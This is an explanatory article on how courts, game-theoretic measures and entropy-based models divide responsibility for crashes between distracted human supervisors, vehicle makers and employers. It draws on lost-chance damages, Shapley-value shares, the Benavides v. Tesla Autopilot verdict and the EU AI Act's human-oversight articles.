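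In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court in Massachusetts adopted a proportional rule for medical negligence, multiplying the full damages by the lost chance. The jury had found that a patient with stomach cancer had a 37.5% chance of survival at the time of the doctor's negligence, and awarded 37.5% of $875,000, or $328,125. Under the same rule, the supervisor with the phone would pay $7,600. This is fairer than an all-or-nothing rule, but the payment is too low if only supervisors who crash have to pay.

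Owens (2011), in *Mohr v. Grantham*, applied the idea to a patient whom a stroke had left permanently disabled and who claimed that negligent treatment had deprived her of a better outcome. A dissenting justice at the Washington Supreme Court objected that doctors would have to pay without proof that they caused the injury, while someone suing a lawyer would still need such proof. Supervisors could make the same complaint if other drivers paid only for harm they had probably caused.

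Dore's opinion contains a possible answer. In a typical case, the defendant creates the danger, but Group Health had failed to protect a patient from harm that came from another source. In a case like that, a court has to consider what might have happened as well as what did. A supervisor has the same kind of duty, because the software creates the danger and the supervisor's job is to stop it.

Criminal courts can't divide a conviction the way civil courts can divide damages. In 1957, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided the case of a lorry driver who had overtaken a drunk cyclist too closely. The cyclist fell under the wheels and died, but might well have died even if the driver had left enough room. The court did not hold the driver criminally responsible for the death because it could not be almost certain that careful driving would have prevented it.

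The legal scholar Claus Roxin argued in 1962 that increasing the risk beyond what the law allows should be enough to convict a careless driver of causing a death. Critics reply that this convicts people who may not have caused the death, even though doubts should favour the accused. The supervisor with the phone would be guilty on Roxin's theory but not under the near-certainty rule.

Even the near-certainty rule depends on the choice of draw. With a 6 s window, an attentive supervisor brakes in time on 99% of occasions, which seems almost certain, but with the same draw, the probability that attention would have prevented this particular collision is 87%. The near-certainty rule is still better for convictions for causing death, because lawmakers can punish phone use directly, without anyone having to guess whether it caused a death.

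### Can anyone be 38% to blame for a death?

The table compares the results for two supervisors who braked too late. The damages are based on a loss of $20,000, and the criminal verdicts are for a case in which someone died.

| Approach | Holding a phone | Attentive |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the probability of harm | 0.38 | 0 |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, with a $5 cost and N = $100 | 0.36 | 0 |
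| Vallentyne, after the harm, with a 20% chance of picking up the phone | 0.43 | 0 |
| Chockler and Halpern's blame, with the beliefs the supervisor should have had | 0.38 | 0 |
| Probability that attention would have prevented it, same draw | 54% | 0% |
| Probability that attention would have prevented it, fresh draw | 68% | 68% |
| Full damages if causation is more likely than not | $20,000 | Nothing |
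| Damages in proportion to the lost chance | $7,600 | Nothing |
| Near-certain avoidability | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Roxin's risk-increase theory | Guilty | Not guilty |

One objection is that telling a victim's family the supervisor was 38% to blame would sound absurd, because death doesn't come in degrees. The objection is right about the 54%. Given the same draw of reaction time, the phone either determined whether the victim died or had no effect, so the 54% measures only the judge's uncertainty about which is true. A court likewise would not give 54% of a prison sentence to a defendant who was 54% likely to be guilty.

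The 0.38 is easier to defend because it measures how much danger the supervisor added once the software had failed, and danger comes in degrees. But it isn't an amount of blame, because blame also depends on how bad the harm was. A supervisor who scores 0.38 for a death can deserve far more blame than one who scores 1 for a dented bumper. The score also doesn't mean that someone else must be to blame for the other 62%. A judge could tell the family that the supervisor was wrong to use the phone and that using it more than doubled the chance of a collision once the software failed, but that nobody can know whether the victim would have lived if the supervisor hadn't used it.

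## Dividing responsibility between the supervisor and others

Even an attentive supervisor brakes too late in 32% of cases in the running example, and other people could have prevented most of those collisions. If the window were 5 s instead of 3 s, the attentive supervisor would brake in time in 96% of cases and the supervisor with the phone in 77%.

The car's maker has some control over the window. If the software normally began slowing for stopped vehicles 2 s earlier (40 metres at 72 km/h), supervisors would notice 2 s earlier when it failed to slow. The maker could also add a separate emergency brake, and a company that employs supervisors could shorten their shifts or enforce a ban on phones. When several parties could each have prevented the same collision, applying a single-person formula to each of them can assign more total responsibility than there is harm.

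### Sharing out an avoidable crash

Mu and Najib illustrate the problem with two driverless cars approaching a snowy junction, one westbound and one northbound. Neither brakes, and they crash. Braking would have had an 80% chance of stopping the westbound car and a 40% chance of stopping the northbound car, and either car stopping would have prevented the crash. Given that the other car didn't brake, the westbound car could have lowered the chance of a crash by 80 percentage points and the northbound car by 40. These reductions add up to 120 points, but the chance of a crash with neither car braking was only 100%.

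Their solution first gives every group of parties a value equal to the lowest chance of harm that everyone outside the group could still achieve while the group does exactly what it did.

| Cars that keep to what they did | What the others do | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Both | – | 100% |
| Westbound only | Northbound brakes | 60% |
| Northbound only | Westbound brakes | 20% |
| Neither | Both brake | 12% |

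The Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory for dividing a joint result, then averages how much each party adds. The westbound car's failure to brake raises the chance of a crash from 12% to 60% if the northbound car brakes, and from 20% to 100% if it doesn't. These increases of 48 and 80 points average 64, so the westbound car's degree of responsibility is 0.64. The northbound car's failure to brake adds 8 or 40 points, so its degree is 0.24. With more than two parties, the average covers every order in which they could join the group.

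The two shares add up to 0.88, which is the 100% chance of a crash minus the 12% that would have remained if both cars had braked. Mu and Najib prove that the shares always add up to this avoidable part of the risk, and that a party whose conduct makes no difference gets 0. The westbound car's share is larger because it was more likely to stop if it braked.

### The supervisor and the maker

Suppose the maker of the car in the running example left out an automatic stop that would have prevented the collision in 80% of cases, and that the stop would have failed independently of the supervisor. With an attentive supervisor and the automatic stop, the chance of a collision would have been 0.32 × 0.20, or 6.4%. The table applies Mu and Najib's measure to three supervisors.

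| Supervisor | Chance of a collision | Supervisor's share | Maker's share | Unavoidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never tries to brake | 100% | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Tries with a phone in hand | 70% | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Attentive but too late | 32% | 0 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

The shares for the supervisor with the phone are easier to understand as counts. Suppose 1,000 such supervisors face the stopped vehicle, and the phone never helps anyone brake in time.

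| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| The supervisor brakes in time despite the phone | 300 |
| Only putting the phone away would have prevented the collision | 76 |
| Only the automatic stop would have prevented it | 256 |
| Either would have prevented it | 304 |
| Even both together would not have prevented it | 64 |

The supervisor's share consists of the 76 collisions that only attention would have prevented and half of the 304 that either party could have prevented, or 228 in total. The maker's share is 256 + 152, or 408. Nobody is responsible for the other 64.

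An attentive supervisor who brakes too late has a responsibility of 0, as under most of the one-person formulas, because the measure depends on choices, not on unlucky reaction times. Likewise, if Mu and Najib both brake and their cars slide into each other anyway, neither is responsible, although the chance of a crash was 12%.

It is harder to accept that the maker's share doubles from 0.26 to 0.53 depending on what the supervisor does, because the maker took the same decision in all three cases, long before the supervisor acted. The larger share makes sense as a description of how much the missing stop mattered on that occasion, but a judgement of the design decision should use what the maker could have predicted. If a fifth of supervisors hold a phone and the rest are attentive, the maker's average share is 0.29.

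### Assumptions behind the shares

The supervisor's share of 0.23 is the average of how much the phone raises the chance of a collision without an automatic stop (38 percentage points) and with one (7.6 points). Including the second case lowers the supervisor's share, even though the car had no automatic stop. The 0.38 remains the better measure of the supervisor's conduct alone.

Mu and Najib also consider parties who weigh their responsibility against their own gain. This shows a weakness in using the shares to set payments. When the supervisor holds a phone, adding the automatic stop would reduce the chance of a collision by 56 percentage points, but the maker's share would fall by only 41 points. The rest of the benefit would go to the supervisor, whose share would drop from 0.23 to 0.08. A maker who paid only its share of the damage would therefore have too little reason to install the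 stop. To have enough reason in this case, it would have to pay about 1.4 times its share.

The shares also divide the probability of a collision, while people usually want to divide responsibility for a collision that has happened. Dividing each share by the 70% chance of a collision gives 33% for the supervisor, 58% for the maker and 9% for nobody. These figures are averages over many collisions, as is the 54% probability that attention would have prevented the collision.

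Triantafyllou and colleagues assign responsibility for a harm that actually occurred by looking for the decisions that were critical to it. Their methods don't let a party lower its responsibility by making more mistakes, which Chockler and Halpern's older formula allows. Under the older formula, a maker that would have had to correct three design errors to prevent a collision gets a third of the responsibility of a maker with a single decisive error.

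Parties missing from the model get no responsibility, and leaving them out affects everyone else's share. Suppose the supervisor's employer could have installed a camera that makes supervisors put their phones away. Including the employer reduces the supervisor's share from 0.23 to 0.14 and the maker's from 0.41 to 0.36, and gives the employer 0.14. The supervisor and the employer get equal shares because either could have prevented the phone use. The measure doesn't account for the fact that the supervisor picked up the phone, or for how much the camera would have cost.

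### Automatic braking or a warning

A maker could also have the car warn the supervisor instead of stopping automatically. Inagaki and Sheridan compare the two for a driver who hasn't braked although the vehicle ahead is slowing sharply. In both cases the computer has to recognise the danger and that the driver isn't braking, but a warning works only if the driver then responds in time. If the computer makes each judgement correctly 95% of the time, automatic braking prevents 90% of the accidents. A warning prevents 61% if drivers respond in time 68% of the time, and 27% if they do so 30% of the time.

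The proof assumes that the brakes always work once the computer applies them. If they prevented the accident only 80% of the time, automatic braking would still be better in this example, at 72%. It would be worse than a warning only if the brakes worked less often than drivers responded in time.

Both systems sometimes react to a danger that isn't there. An unnecessary warning is annoying, but unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose one unnecessary stop in twenty causes a collision as serious as the one in the running example. With attentive supervisors, the automatic stop would then do more good than harm if it made fewer than about five unnecessary stops for every real software failure. With supervisors on their phones, the limit would be about eleven.

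A computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more information. Waiting suits automatic braking better than warnings, because a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond. Inagaki and Sheridan also report simulator experiments in which drivers accepted automatic braking but were less willing to accept a system that blocked a lane change they had started. They suggest that people may more readily let a machine do what they failed to do than let it stop them from doing what they want.

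The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. If this means that a human must always be in control, automatic braking isn't allowed, even though it would prevent more accidents.

### How much of the result depends on the human

Another approach sets aside what people should have done and measures how much of a joint decision depends on the human. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, do this with entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

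human share = uncertainty about the action when the machine's output is known / uncertainty about the action when it is unknown

Suppose an alarm sounds on half of all occasions, and an operator does what it indicates 90% of the time, whether or not it sounds. The uncertainty about the operator's action is 1 bit if we don't know whether the alarm sounded and 0.47 bits if we do, so the operator's share of responsibility is 0.47. If the operator follows the alarm 99% of the time, the share drops to 0.08.

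Douer and Meyer apply this to a weapon system in which a machine identifies targets and a human has the final say. The human's share of responsibility falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero when the machine is more than three times as good. These results assume that the human and the machine weigh the possible errors in the same way. A person with the final say can therefore contribute very little, and Douer and Meyer warn that calling such a person responsible could expose them to unjustified legal liability.

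The model also predicts behaviour fairly well. In two laboratory experiments in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), its predictions correlated strongly with people's actual contributions and with their own ratings of those contributions. The exception was people who were poor at the task but had a much better system to help them. They relied on the system too little and took on more responsibility than was optimal.

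The measure is less useful for the running example. Over all trips, the software nearly always decides whether the car brakes, so the supervisor's share is close to 0. On trips where the software fails without an alarm, only the supervisor's response varies, so the share is 1, with or without a phone. An alarm that influenced the supervisor would lower that share, so a maker could increase the supervisor's responsibility by leaving the alarm out. Under Mu and Najib's measure, leaving out a useful safeguard increases the maker's responsibility, which is more sensible. Douer and Meyer also acknowledge in the 2020 revision of *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* that their model ignores time, so it can't account for a 3 s window.

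*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds a score for how reasonable a person's choice was in a single past event, given what they knew. The score is e^(V − V*), where V is the expected value of that choice and V* is the expected value of the best available choice. The best choice therefore scores 1, and so does an attentive supervisor, no matter how late they respond.

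If the software fails once in a thousand trips, using the phone costs $7.60 per trip in expected damage. If using it is worth $5 to the supervisor, the choice is $2.60 worse than watching the road and scores e^−2.6, or 0.07. Counting the money in hundreds of dollars would raise the score to 0.97, so anyone who uses this score has to justify the scale.

A person's influence can also change during a shift. *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) models decisions that develop over time. It finds that a machine needs to be good at a task to have much influence on a person, but that even a very good machine is unlikely to change the mind of someone who is also good at it. The balance is sensitive to changes in the person's ability, for example through tiredness, and Saad and Meyer call this a "Responsibility Cliff". An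 operator who makes real decisions in the morning might mostly follow the machine by the evening, even though their formal duties haven't changed.

### How a jury divided a real crash

In August 2025, a Miami jury had to divide responsibility for a fatal crash between a distracted driver and Tesla, which made the car's automation. In April 2019, the driver, George McGee, was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped a phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend.

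The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee had already settled and was not a defendant. Benson & Bingham's *Would Recent Multi-million Dollar Verdict Against Tesla Happen in Nevada* puts the victims' compensation at $129 million and Tesla's share at $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla therefore owes almost twice the full compensation, although the jury assigned it a third of the responsibility.

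According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, the victims' lawyers argued that the car should have had three more safeguards: a block on using Autopilot in that area, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Before the trial, Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to dismiss the case. As Stempel (2025) reports in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, she answered that driving unsafely did not automatically make McGee solely responsible, particularly as McGee had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She also thought Tesla's warnings might be hard to find in the manual on the car's touchscreen.

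Tesla argued after the trial that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce adds that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that no car in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It also objects that cars that brake for hazards outside the lane would brake for things that aren't there, a problem that Inagaki and Sheridan describe.

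Much of this dispute is about how well the missing safeguards would have worked, and the shares under Mu and Najib's measure depend heavily on the answer. For the supervisor with the phone, the maker bears 64% of the avoidable part if the automatic stop works 80% of the time, a third if it works about 31% of the time, and nothing if it never works. The verdict doesn't imply that the jury thought Tesla's missing safeguards had a 31% chance of working, because jurors divide fault and can also consider warnings, duties and how careless each side was.

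The same percentages would have had a different effect if McGee himself had sued Tesla. As Marquette Law School explains, a driver who was 67% responsible would collect nothing in most American states. In those states, a graded judgement of responsibility again leads to an all-or-nothing payment.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

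### Duties of makers and employers

Under one of the two tests in Florida product liability law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Courts apply the test using the technical knowledge available when the maker built the product. Phone use would presumably be a foreseeable risk of a 3 s window.

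The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also regulates human supervision of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including some that help to run electricity and water supplies. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, not trusting them too much, and being able to override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. Cars mostly come under separate vehicle safety rules, so Article 14 would not directly apply to the running example.

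The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties in most high-risk uses. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest, so employers need to check which date is in force.

Neither article sets a maximum response time or a minimum chance of success. A stop button formally meets the requirement even if an attentive operator can press it in time in only 68% of cases. An employer that wants to show its oversight is effective should therefore measure how long its operators take to respond, compare this with the time they have, and give the job to a machine if too many would be late.
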